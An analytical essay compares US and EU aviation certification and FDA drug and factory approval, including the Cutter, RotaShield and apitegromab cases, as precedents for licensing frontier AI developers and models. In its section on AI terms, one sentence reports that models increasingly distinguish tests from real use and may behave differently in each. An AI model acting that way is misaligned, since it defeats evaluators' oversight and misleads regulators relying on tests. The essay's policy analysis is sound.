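# Licensing the product and the producer: aviation and drug regulation as models for frontier AI

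## Why some industries license both the product and the producer

Regulators of aircraft and medicines grant two kinds of permission. Product approval allows the sale or use of a particular design, such as an aircraft type or a drug, based on evidence about that product. Organization approval allows a firm to design, make or operate products, based on evidence about its people, facilities and procedures. An airliner with an approved design still has to come from an approved factory and, if it carries paying passengers, fly for an approved airline. There is now a similar debate about whether governments should license the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the systems themselves, both or neither.

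Regulators license the product and the producer separately because either can be good while the other is bad. A factory can make poor copies of a sound design, an airline can neglect the maintenance of a sound aircraft, and a careful firm can build an unsafe design exactly as drawn. Regulators also learn little about one by checking the other. They can't tell much from a prototype's test flight about whether the factory will tighten the bolts on the four-hundredth copy, or from a spotless factory about whether the wing is strong enough.

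Both industries also require a separate decision to release each aircraft or batch of drugs. Under the US statute in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the regulator certifies an aircraft's design, then certifies that a manufacturer's duplicates will conform to it, then certifies each finished aircraft. Drug companies make the release decision themselves. US rules, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)*, give a quality control unit inside the company the authority to approve or reject what it produces. Deciding on each batch separately also makes it possible to recall one without the rest, as Merck did in 2013 with a single batch of its vaccine Gardasil, whose design was not in doubt. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Safety Concerns* records that a manufacturing error might have left glass particles in a few vials.

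### Four combinations of product and producer

In the table below, "competent" means able to make or operate the product reliably. An honest, well-meaning firm may not be competent in this sense.

| | Competent organization | Incompetent organization |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound product** | Items are normally safe, and both checks should pass. | Bad copies, or bad operation, of a good design. Organization approval should catch this, with the release decision on each item as a backstop. Example: Cutter's polio vaccine, 1955. |
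| **Unsound product** | Faithful copies of a harmful design. Product approval should catch this. Example: the RotaShield vaccine, 1998–99. | Either check should stop this, though curing one fault leaves the other in place. |

US authorities licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on April 12, 1955, and six companies had approval to make it. One of them, Cutter Laboratories, shipped batches that contained live virus, and recalled its vaccine on April 27. About 200,000 people caught the virus from those batches, around 164 of them were paralyzed and 10 died, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. The batches had passed the required safety tests, according to the CDC. Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review of Offit's history, attributes the key manufacturing flaw to a changed filtration method and says more sensitive tests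 would have kept the bad vaccine off the market. Offit found no callous negligence, and Cutter's safety testers had injected their own children with the vaccine. He also found the filtration change at more than one company, so it is harder here than in the table to distinguish a bad producer from a badly specified process.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved RotaShield in 1998 as the first vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection. Soon afterwards, some infants developed a rare obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself. Two emergency investigations found that the vaccine caused the condition in some healthy babies under 12 months, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. Better manufacturing or closer inspection of each batch would not have helped, because every dose could match the approved design and still do harm.

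The government had approved Cutter as a producer and RotaShield as a product, so in both cases the relevant check existed and failed. Successes are harder to find in histories like these because there are no victims to count when a regulator blocks an unsafe factory or drug.

### Buyers cannot judge safety

The economic case for any check at all starts with buyers who cannot see the quality of what they are buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. Suppose that quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at x, and that a buyer who knew its quality would value it at 1.5x. Every car is worth more to the buyer than to the owner, so both could gain from a sale. But buyers see only the price, p. Owners offer only cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and a buyer values the average car at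 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys and both sides lose the gains from trade.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counter the problem, among them guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. A brand name works because disappointed customers can stop buying. This works less well for medicines. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a consumer usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a drug is safe or will work. A patient who gets worse may also blame the illness rather than the drug.

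Buyers' ignorance is not enough by itself to justify a license. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that "lemons" problems arise wherever buyers know less than sellers, but found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off. Buyers' ignorance is also not a basis for deciding whether to license the product or the firm.

A case for licensing also needs a reason to act before harm occurs rather than let victims sue afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A crash or a contaminated vaccine can easily cost more than the responsible firm owns,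 and a firm that cannot pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. Lawsuits may well be cheaper to run, though, because courts deal only with the cases that go wrong, while inspectors have to visit every firm.

### Tests cover only a sample

Regulators look at the producer as well as the product because they cannot test everything that matters about every item. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys the tablets and most of the batch has to go to patients. If one tablet in a thousand is bad, the batch holds 2,000 bad tablets, and the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent. The laboratory would have to destroy some 3,000 tablets to bring that chance below 5 percent. Even this assumes that the bad tablets are scattered evenly and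 that the test detects every one, which the test used in the Cutter case failed to do.

Regulators look at how the firm works, including the condition of the building, the calibration of equipment and the training of staff. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that apply to a firm's planning, its actions and its outputs. It argues that rules about planning and management do comparatively well when firms differ greatly from one another and their outputs are hard to monitor. One of its cases is meat processing. US inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to identify the points in their own production where contamination could be controlled, set limits for each point, monitor them and keep records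 that inspectors could read.

The drawback of this approach is that evidence about a firm is only indirect evidence about what it sells. Coglianese and Lazer warn that it can be unclear what good management consists of. Under US drug law, for example, if a company breaks the manufacturing rules, every drug it makes under those conditions is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug, but the FDA usually advises patients taking such a drug to continue.

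Product tests also have a sampling problem that good manufacturing can't solve, because the tests cover a limited number of people and conditions. More than 40 million people received the 1976 swine flu vaccine. According to the CDC, it raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological disorder, by about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. A trial with 10,000 participants would have produced, on average, 0.1 extra cases.

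### Later changes escape the original test

A product approval is based on the product as it was when tested. Afterwards, suppliers change, machines wear, experienced staff leave, and a manager finds a quicker way to filter a vaccine. A regulator could require a new product approval after every change, but most changes are harmless and reviewing them all would create a long backlog. With organization approval, the regulator instead checks that the firm has a system for noticing changes and judging their effects, and then keeps checking that system. Similarly, "current good manufacturing practice" includes the word "current" because equipment that was the best available 10 or 20 years ago may no longer be adequate.

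How much this reason matters depends on the industry. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts drugs with banking. It argues that a medicine already on the market seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight. It places advanced AI closer to banking. The contrast holds for tablets already made but is less persuasive for the next batch, because the factory may have changed in the meantime. That possibility is a large part of why drug regulators inspect factories.

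### The AI terms needed for the comparison

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it and controls its release. Training feeds examples to a large network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the outputs improve. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on selected data or with rewards for good answers to shape how it behaves. They usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until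 they are satisfied with the results.

Safeguards are measures that make a model less likely to cause harm. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse some requests and use separate software to block dangerous questions or answers. The public therefore uses more than a set of weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can remove safeguards from a downloaded model more easily than from a hosted one. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, which can happen before a public release or without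 one, and outsiders generally know little about it. After release, developers often fine-tune a model again or change the software around it without repeating the expensive first stage of training.

Sampling and later change are already problems for AI regulators. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* attributes this partly to inflated scores and test settings unlike the real world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently in each, a problem drug regulators do not face.

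OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Policy has since moved toward having developers publish safety frameworks, which are written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across their models. Four positions on licensing remain in play:

- Governments should license both the developer and each frontier model, because each license covers failures that the other misses.
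- Governments should regulate the developer instead of each model, the view of Ball and Ramakrishnan, because companies change more slowly than models and some dangers, such as the theft of a secret algorithm, are not properties of a model at all.
- Governments should approve each frontier model before release, because a capable developer can still produce a dangerous model.
- Governments should require neither license and rely on lighter measures, such as the private audits after training in a US draft bill of June 2026, which, as IAPP's *A View from DC* reports, would give no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

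## How aviation certifies the design, the factory, each aircraft and the airline

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, its factory and each finished aircraft under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*). The airline needs a fourth certificate under Part 119 (eCFR, *Certification*).

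| Certificate | Holder | Main evidence | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type certificate** | Usually the designer, who can sell or license it | Drawings, calculations and tests showing that the design meets the safety rules | Seeking production and airworthiness certificates for that design | Until the holder surrenders it or the FAA ends it |
| **Production certificate** | A manufacturer with rights to the design, who cannot transfer the certificate | An approved quality system and FAA inspections | Building the listed models | Until the holder surrenders it or the FAA ends it |
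| **Airworthiness certificate** | The aircraft's registered owner; it passes to the next owner with the aircraft | A match with the approved design, and safe condition | Flying that one aircraft | While the aircraft stays on the US register and its maintenance follows the rules |
| **Air carrier certificate** | The airline | Qualified managers, suitable equipment and proving tests | The operations that the FAA has listed for that airline | Until the holder surrenders it or the FAA ends it |

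### Approving the design

Suppose a US company has designed a new twin-engine jet. It first applies for a type certificate, which any interested person may do. The application needs little more than a drawing of the jet from three sides and some preliminary data. The company does not have to show beforehand that it is good at designing aircraft.

The company and the FAA then settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application. For an airliner, they are mainly Part 25, the standards for large transport airplanes. The application lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period, so the company cannot keep old rules indefinitely by filing early. If the work overruns, it has to file again or accept rules that were in force no more than five years before the certificate is issued.

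When a new design has a feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. This works well when most of the aircraft is conventional and the regulator needs new standards only for the exceptions. A regulator of frontier AI models would have no comparable rulebook to start from.

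The company does most of the testing. Before it hands an aircraft to the FAA for a test, it has to check that the materials, parts and assembly match the drawings, and it may not alter the aircraft between that check and the test. It flies the jet first and sends the FAA a report signed by its own test pilot. Then it makes any further flight tests the FAA considers necessary. These include flying the jet for at least 300 hours to show reliability if its turbine engines are of a type not used before in a certificated aircraft, or at least 150 hours if they are not. The company has to stop the flight tests if its pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required one. At the end it gives the FAA a statement that the design complies and explains how it showed compliance.

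The FAA has to make two findings of its own. The first is that the design meets every applicable airworthiness requirement, or that other factors make up for any shortfall and provide equivalent safety. The second is that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a dangerous jet can fail even if it satisfies every specific rule. If the jet passes on both counts, the company is entitled to the certificate, even if it is badly managed.

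The FAA approves a "type design" that covers materials and manufacturing processes as well as drawings, because the strength of a part depends on how it is made. A factory that changes a process can therefore be changing the design.

These procedures depend heavily on what the company tells the regulator. In December 2020, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress required companies to disclose safety-critical information about large airliners. They must describe any system that can act on the controls without a command from the pilots, and any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. They must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. A knowing violation can cost up to $1 million. The FAA must also revoke the pilot certificate of any licensed airline pilot who knowingly makes a false statement on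 these matters on the company's behalf.

### Approving the factory

The type certificate lets the company build the jet, but normally for only six months. After that it needs a production certificate. To get one, it has to explain who is responsible for what, name an "accountable manager" with authority over all production, and submit a manual describing its quality system for the FAA's approval.

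Part 21 lists 15 elements that this quality system must include. Suppose a supplier delivers a box of brackets with the holes in the wrong place. The factory needs procedures for checking suppliers' parts against the design, identifying and setting aside the bad ones, and finding and removing the cause. Only authorized people may decide what happens to the brackets, and the factory must make any it discards unusable. It also needs a procedure for a "quality escape", in which some of the brackets have already left on finished aircraft. It must have a way to pass on reports of failures in service, so that the holder of the design approval can decide whether to change the design or the maintenance instructions. Other elements include calibrating instruments, auditing the system internally and keeping records, for five years in most cases and ten for critical components.

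The FAA may inspect the quality system, the buildings and the aircraft, including at suppliers' premises. The company needs FAA approval before it moves a factory. It must also notify the FAA immediately of any change that may affect inspection, conformity to the design or airworthiness. The certificate lists every model that the company may build, so approval to build one jet does not automatically cover the next.

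A type certificate can be transferred to a new holder, but a production certificate cannot. A design stays much the same when its owner changes, whereas the FAA's approval of a factory depends on the people and procedures there.

### Approving each aircraft

The owner of a finished jet applies for its airworthiness certificate. The FAA must find that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation, but how closely it checks depends on whether the manufacturer has a production certificate. If the manufacturer is still building under the type certificate alone, it must supply a statement of conformity and the FAA must inspect the aircraft. If it has a production certificate, the owner is entitled to the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still choose to inspect.

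Organization approval therefore adds a second check and also reduces the regulator's checking of each product. This saves a great deal of labor, but a misjudgment about the factory can affect every aircraft it builds. The nearly new 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024 came from a factory with a production certificate.

Some checks on individual aircraft remain. The manufacturer normally has to flight-test every one. Under the 2020 law, it also faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each aircraft it presents for a first airworthiness certificate knowing that the aircraft does not match the approved design.

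After delivery, the type certificate holder must report serious failures, including fires, engine failures and brake failures, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. If the FAA orders a correction and finds that it requires a new design, the holder must submit the design for approval and then make it available to every operator of the type.

### Approving the airline

An airline that wants to fly the jet needs an air carrier certificate, and must apply at least 90 days before it intends to start. It must conduct proving tests under the operating and maintenance rules it would have to follow once certified. The FAA then decides whether the airline has the right equipment and can operate safely.

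The certificate contains little more than the airline's name, its base, a number and a date. A separate document, the operations specifications, lists the kinds of flights the airline may make, its routes and airports, and the time limits for overhauling and inspecting its equipment. It also identifies each aircraft by serial number. The airline may use only the aircraft and airports listed there. Because the jet in this example is new to airline service, even an established airline would have to apply at least 90 days ahead to add it. An airline that has not flown scheduled services for more than 30 days must give the FAA five days' notice before it resumes them, and make itself available for a full re-examination.

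Airlines flying large aircraft under Part 121, the rules for major carriers, must normally fill five management posts with qualified people who work full time:

- The director of safety must have suitable training, experience and expertise, but the rules set no particular license or number of years.
- The director of operations needs an airline transport pilot certificate, three years as a pilot in command and three years of managing or supervising airline operations.
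- The chief pilot needs the same pilot certificate and three years as a pilot in command.
- The director of maintenance must be a licensed mechanic with experience of maintaining aircraft, supervising that work and returning aircraft to service.
- The chief inspector must have been a fully rated mechanic for at least three years and have worked as a maintenance inspector.

The airline must tell the FAA within ten days when one of these people leaves or is replaced. The FAA can accept fewer posts or different experience if the airline shows that it can still operate safely. These rules require more of individuals than the factory rules do, because a factory's accountable manager needs authority over production but no particular license.

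An airline also needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation, of which the FAA is a part. The Department must find that the applicant is "fit, willing and able" to provide the service. In practice, it examines the managers' competence, the company's finances and its record of obeying the law. The FAA will not issue an air carrier certificate until the airline has this authority, so an airline with excellent pilots and sound aircraft can still fail to get a certificate because it lacks money.

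Financial checks are partly safety checks, because an airline short of cash may be tempted to put off maintenance. Under Part 119, the FAA can refuse a certificate to a commercial operator that flies within a single state if its finances would prevent it from operating safely. Those using large aircraft must send the FAA a balance sheet and a forecast of six months' income and spending.

### Suspending or revoking a certificate

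Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*, the FAA may reinspect an aircraft or a production certificate holder at any time. Part 119 gives it a similar right to inspect airlines, and an airline that refuses to produce its records can lose its certificate for that reason alone. The FAA can amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require doing so. It normally gives the holder its reasons and a chance to answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal usually puts the order on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency.

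The FAA can also restrict an airline without closing it, for example by amending its operations specifications to withdraw permission for one route or one aircraft. It must normally give the airline at least seven days to comment, and the change takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the airline is notified of the decision. In an emergency, the change takes effect on the day the airline is notified.

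An airworthiness certificate can lapse without any order, because it remains effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft under the rules. The FAA may also refuse to give a new airline an air carrier certificate if one of its key managers or major owners held a similar position at an airline that lost its certificate, and materially contributed to the loss. Otherwise the people who ran a dangerous airline could close it and open another under a new name.

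### Safety management systems

A factory's quality system does little about hazards that come from the design, or from an airline's schedule, a training course or a new airport. A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards and reducing their risks, including hazards that arise even when no one has broken a rule.

Part 5 of the regulations sets out the elements of such a system. Senior managers adopt a safety policy and take responsibility for it. Staff analyze the company's operations and identify hazards, which the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* defines broadly as conditions or objects that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Staff estimate how likely and how severe the results could be, introduce controls, and collect evidence on whether the controls work. The company also trains its employees and tells them what it has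 learned. For instance, an airline planning flights to a mountain airport might decide that the risk is acceptable only with extra pilot training, and then check flight data for unstable approaches.

In 2015, the FAA required Part 121 airlines to adopt safety management systems within three years, according to Global Aerospace's *FAA Expands Safety Management System (SMS) Regulations in 2024*. Manufacturers could take part voluntarily. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which took effect on May 28, 2024, extended the requirement to charter, commuter and air tour operators, companies that license their designs to other manufacturers, and companies that build a product under a production certificate and also own or license its type certificate. The trade publication Runway Girl Network reported that the rule requires sharing information about hazards with other aviation organizations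 and sets deadlines of one to three years, so the last deadlines fall in 2027.

Alberts (2024), in *FAA 14 CFR Part 5 Overview*, explained that one reason for the change was to align US practice with Annex 19, a safety standard from the UN's aviation agency that covers companies designing or making aircraft, engines and propellers. The new duty is still narrower than a license for designers. It exempts companies whose only approval is for a modification to someone else's aircraft. Like other evidence about management, a safety management system is also only an indirect guide to the safety of the product.

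### Europe approves the designer, while the US delegates

In the European Union, a company must hold a design organisation approval before it can get a type certificate for an airliner. To get the approval, it must show that it has suitable staff and a system for controlling its design work. That system must include an independent check, inside the company, of the evidence that each design complies. Factories need a separate production organisation approval.

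The US has no equivalent for designers. Instead, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* allows the FAA to delegate the examinations, tests and inspections behind a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate, to qualified private persons. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present system for companies, in which a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees and pays them to make findings on the FAA's behalf. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the unit may, for example, approve changes to the manufacturer's designs.

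AIN (2007) reported that the FAA preferred to delegate to organizations because it could oversee each unit's experience and procedures as one system instead of supervising every designee separately. The reasoning behind organization approval is similar, but the legal position is different. An approved European company exercises its own privileges, whereas an American delegate exercises the FAA's authority, which the FAA can take back at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The FAA can also reconsider and reverse any individual finding.

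Congress tightened delegation in 2020. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate findings about a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the agency has reviewed the company's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA also now approves or rejects each person a company proposes for its delegated unit. Under the U.S. Code, it can let a company with a safety management system appoint someone conditionally for up to 30 days while it decides.

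The US came close to licensing designers. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) included draft legislation for design organization certificates. Congress authorized the certificates in 2003, but the FAA could not issue any for seven years. In AVweb's *New Certifications Rules Help Manufacturers*, an official of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association said the plan would bring US rules into line with Europe's and give manufacturers more control over certification.

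A joint committee of officials and industry representatives worked out the details. Its May 2008 report, in FAA's *Certified Design Organization (CDO) Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2006), proposed that a certified company would determine whether its own design complied. The FAA could then issue a type certificate based on the company's statement, without directly deciding whether the design complied. In exchange, the FAA would approve the company's processes for showing compliance and could observe or audit any of its work. The committee denied that this was self-certification, but the company would have made the findings about its own product, and the FAA would have relied mainly on its judgment of the company for protection.

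In 2012 Congress extended design organization certificates to cover production and told the FAA to issue the combined certificates by January 1, 2013, as ARSA (2012), a trade association for repair stations, explained. The deadline passed without a working program. In December 2020 Congress replaced the provision with the new duty to disclose safety-critical information, in the same subsection of the statute. Design organization certificates still appear in a general list of certificates the FAA may issue, but Part 21 has no procedure for issuing one.

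US aviation law is therefore only a partial precedent for licensing AI developers. It licenses factories and airlines, but much of a frontier developer's work, such as deciding how to train a model and what safeguards to add, looks more like design. European aviation law is a better precedent for that work.

### Changing an approved design

When the company later alters its jet, Part 21 classifies the change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A new label on a galley cupboard is likely to be minor, while a more powerful engine is major.

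To make a major change, the company must send the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify that they do. Another company that wants to make a major change needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves the modification alongside the original design. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, the jet needs a new type certificate.

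Much of the argument over a major change is about which year's rules apply. By default, the company must meet the rules in force when it applies to make the change. It can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect. It can also use them where the newer rules would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder for a company to split a large redesign into small steps.

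These exceptions save work on parts that have proved safe, but they also give companies a reason to keep amending an old design. The 2020 law required the FAA to consider whether to bar amendments to type certificates past a certain age, and to decide how far features such as a new flight control system should rule out an amendment. The law also required the FAA to make applicants list all the new systems and intended changes they know of in a single document at the start, so that its staff can see the redesign as a whole.

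Minor changes get much lighter treatment. The company may approve them by a method acceptable to the FAA before it submits any data. A US manufacturer's delegated unit can approve design changes within the limits of its authorization. In Europe, a company with design organisation approval can classify changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones.

A company that wants to avoid a lengthy review has an incentive to classify a change as minor, and the regulator may never look closely at a misclassified change. Auditing how the company classifies its changes is therefore at least as important as reviewing the ones it has classified as major.

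## How drug regulators approve the medicine and inspect the factory

The FAA gives an aircraft factory its own certificate, whereas the FDA judges a drug factory as part of the application for each new drug made there. A company can therefore show that its medicine works and still fail to win approval because of the plant that puts it into vials. This happened to the US company Scholar Rock in September 2025 with apitegromab, its antibody for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease in which patients lose the nerve cells that control their muscles.

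### From the first human trial to the application

Before testing a drug on people, a US company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, with the results of animal studies, the trial plan and a description of how it makes the drug. The company may begin without a license 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency blocks the trial with a "clinical hold". An independent ethics board must also approve the trial. Early trials mainly test safety and dose in small groups. Later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of people if the disease is common enough.

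The manufacturing rules get stricter as a drug moves from early trials to sale. Drugs for the first trials are usually exempt from the detailed GMP regulations because few companies have a settled process for a drug they may soon abandon, but the general duty in the statute still applies. When a company wants to sell the drug, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies and a full description of the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this description goes into a section on "chemistry, manufacturing, and controls", with enough detail for the FDA to make a knowledgeable judgment. The section identifies the plant that carries out each step, the limits the product must meet and the tests used to check them.

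Apitegromab is a biologic, a medicine made from living cells or other biological material, so Scholar Rock filed a biologics license application instead of the new drug application used for most pills. The two applications require similar evidence. Scholar Rock reported that in the main trial, patients on apitegromab did 2.2 points better on a standard scale of movement than patients on placebo. Everyone in the trial also took an existing treatment. About 34 percent of patients on apitegromab gained at least three points, compared with 13.5 percent of those on placebo.

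Scholar Rock used outside companies to make the antibody and put it into vials. The second step, known as fill-finish, took place at Catalent Indiana, a plant in Bloomington that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had acquired in December 2024. Heat would destroy the antibody, so the plant cannot sterilize the sealed vials and has to keep microbes out throughout filling.

### What a factory inspection can stop

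FDA staff decide which of the plants in an application need a pre-approval inspection, and can skip a plant that the agency has recently inspected for similar work. Inspectors check whether the plant is ready to produce at commercial scale and whether its process matches the one in the application. They also compare the application's data with the original laboratory records. The FDA set up the inspection program after a scandal in the late 1980s, in which some makers of generic drugs bribed agency staff or submitted false data. At least one had tested the brand-name drug and presented the results as coming from its own product. Since 2022, inspectors have also looked at how seriously the company took quality while developing the drug.

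By law, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug because of the factory alone, without finding anything wrong with the drug itself. For ordinary drugs, inadequate manufacturing methods, facilities or controls are a ground for refusal separate from lack of safety or effect. The grounds listed on eCFR also include using an unregistered plant and denying inspectors an adequate opportunity to see the facilities and records. For biologics, the Public Health Service Act requires the applicant to show that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so.

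### The refusal of apitegromab

FDA inspectors visited the Bloomington plant between June 23 and July 14, 2025. They were conducting a routine inspection of the whole site rather than one arranged for apitegromab, but the FDA can use either kind when it decides on an application. That September, the agency refused approval in a "complete response letter", which tells an applicant what problems prevent approval. Scholar Rock's *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter (CRL) for Apitegromab* (2025) attributed the refusal solely to the findings at Bloomington, which were not specific to apitegromab. The company added that the FDA had raised no concern about the trial results or the plant that made the antibody.

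The company's account seems fair, though slightly simplified. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, a vendor's summary of the letter, the FDA also asked for revised labeling and updated safety information, and said it would require a ten-year pregnancy safety study if it approved the drug. Such requests are common in refusal letters and would probably not have caused a long delay by themselves.

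Scholar Rock could not fix the main problem because it did not run the plant. Usually, the factory should answer the inspectors' findings satisfactorily before the applicant resubmits, as the FDA told another drug's applicant in a refusal letter (FDA, 2024). In October 2025 the agency classified the Bloomington inspection as "Official Action Indicated", its worst rating. Scholar Rock (2025) told patients that the FDA would typically want a satisfactory follow-up inspection before it approved any new medicine from the plant. The plant could still handle medicines already on the market, as well as apitegromab for clinical trials and for patients receiving it before approval.

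So the FDA kept apitegromab off the market because of a plant that was still filling vials for patients. This difference can be defended, because refusing a new drug withholds a benefit that most patients have not yet had, whereas closing the plant would interrupt treatments people already depend on. ProPublica's *Catalent Indiana, Llc* lists at least nine generic drugs that had come from the site. But the delay harmed patients with a disease that keeps getting worse, and the FDA imposed it without claiming that apitegromab was defective.

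Scholar Rock agreed with the FDA to resubmit its application before the Bloomington plant's reinspection, and added a second US filling plant to the application, according to *Scholar Rock Resubmits Biologics License Application (BLA) for Apitegromab to the FDA*, a notice from the patients' group Cure SMA. On August 7, 2026, the FDA again rated its latest inspection of Bloomington "Official Action Indicated". Scholar Rock (2026) said that it would remove Bloomington from the application and continue with the second plant alone. The FDA approved apitegromab on September 11, 2026, almost a year after refusing it.

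### Why a drug that passes its tests can be "adulterated"

The U.S. Code treats a drug as adulterated if it contains something harmful, such as any "filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance", or lacks something important. In 1962, Congress extended the definition to any drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice (GMP). This let the government act on the way a company made a drug, without having to prove that a particular bottle was bad or that the factory was insanitary.

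The Bloomington case shows why the rule exists. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-20* (2025) recorded more than 20 reports since August 2023 of mammal hair in or around vial stoppers, in some cases touching the drug. The plant tried to pick out the affected vials and released the rest, but customers kept finding hairs. The plant's investigators often concluded that a problem had not affected the product because tests for microbes and toxins were within limits. The plant traced the hairs mainly to its stopper suppliers, but it judged deliveries partly by samples the suppliers had chosen and sent ahead.

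Normal test results were weak evidence because a standard sterility test, like the tablet tests, covers only a small sample, about 20 vials from a large batch of injectable drugs. If one vial in a hundred were contaminated, the sample would contain no contaminated vials about 82 percent of the time. The test is even less likely to catch a rarer problem, such as a hair that carries microbes into a few vials.

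Hair in a vial is itself a defect, so another finding in the same letter shows more clearly that a plant can break the rules even if nobody finds a contaminated vial. A plant that fills sterile drugs has to rehearse with a "media fill", in which workers run the line with a nutrient broth instead of the drug and then check whether anything grows. Since November 2023, the Bloomington plant had stopped more than five of these rehearsals partway. It repeated them successfully and reported no effect on customers' batches. The FDA objected that the plant had not given a root cause that justified stopping and repeating them. If a plant can abandon the runs that are going badly and count only the good ones, a pass no longer shows that the line is clean.

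Scholar Rock had told patients that, by its own assessment, all its vials from Bloomington met the requirements for quality, sterility and safety. This may well be true, but the FDA considered the plant's investigations and sampling unreliable, so outsiders had reason to want more than the company's word.

The drawback of the broad definition is that it applies the same alarming word, "adulterated", to a contaminated drug and to a good drug with poor paperwork. The agency can treat every drug from a failing plant as adulterated, so the law leaves it to judge which ones are worth pursuing.

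### Factory registration in the US and factory authorization in Europe

The FDA does not grant a general permission to make drugs, although companies sometimes advertise an "FDA-approved facility" or a "GMP license" from the agency. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a US drug factory must register it between October 1 and December 31 each year, giving its name, address and contact details. Foreign factories that supply the US must register too. Registration does not mean that the FDA has found the factory satisfactory. The agency inspects registered factories on a schedule based on risk, and visits others because a drug application names them.

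This leaves a gap for drugs that need no individual approval. Many nonprescription medicines in the US can be sold without it if they follow a published standard for their ingredients, doses and labels. A new factory making one of these can register and start shipping before the FDA inspects it. The GMP rules apply from the first batch, but the factory does not have to prove beforehand that it can follow them.

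In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company to get a manufacturing authorization from a national regulator before it makes medicines or imports them from outside the EU. The applicant has to specify the medicines and the places where it will make or check them, and show that it has suitable premises, equipment and control facilities. The regulator inspects before it decides, and it can suspend or revoke the authorization if the company stops meeting the requirements. The manufacturing authorization is separate from the marketing authorization for the drug.

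The company must also have at least one "qualified person" permanently available. This is a named individual, normally with a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject and at least two years of practical experience in testing medicines at an authorized manufacturer. Before a batch goes on sale, the qualified person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it as required by law and the drug's marketing authorization. If the batch comes from outside the EU, the qualified person must normally have it fully tested again after it arrives. A regulator can suspend a qualified person who fails in these duties.

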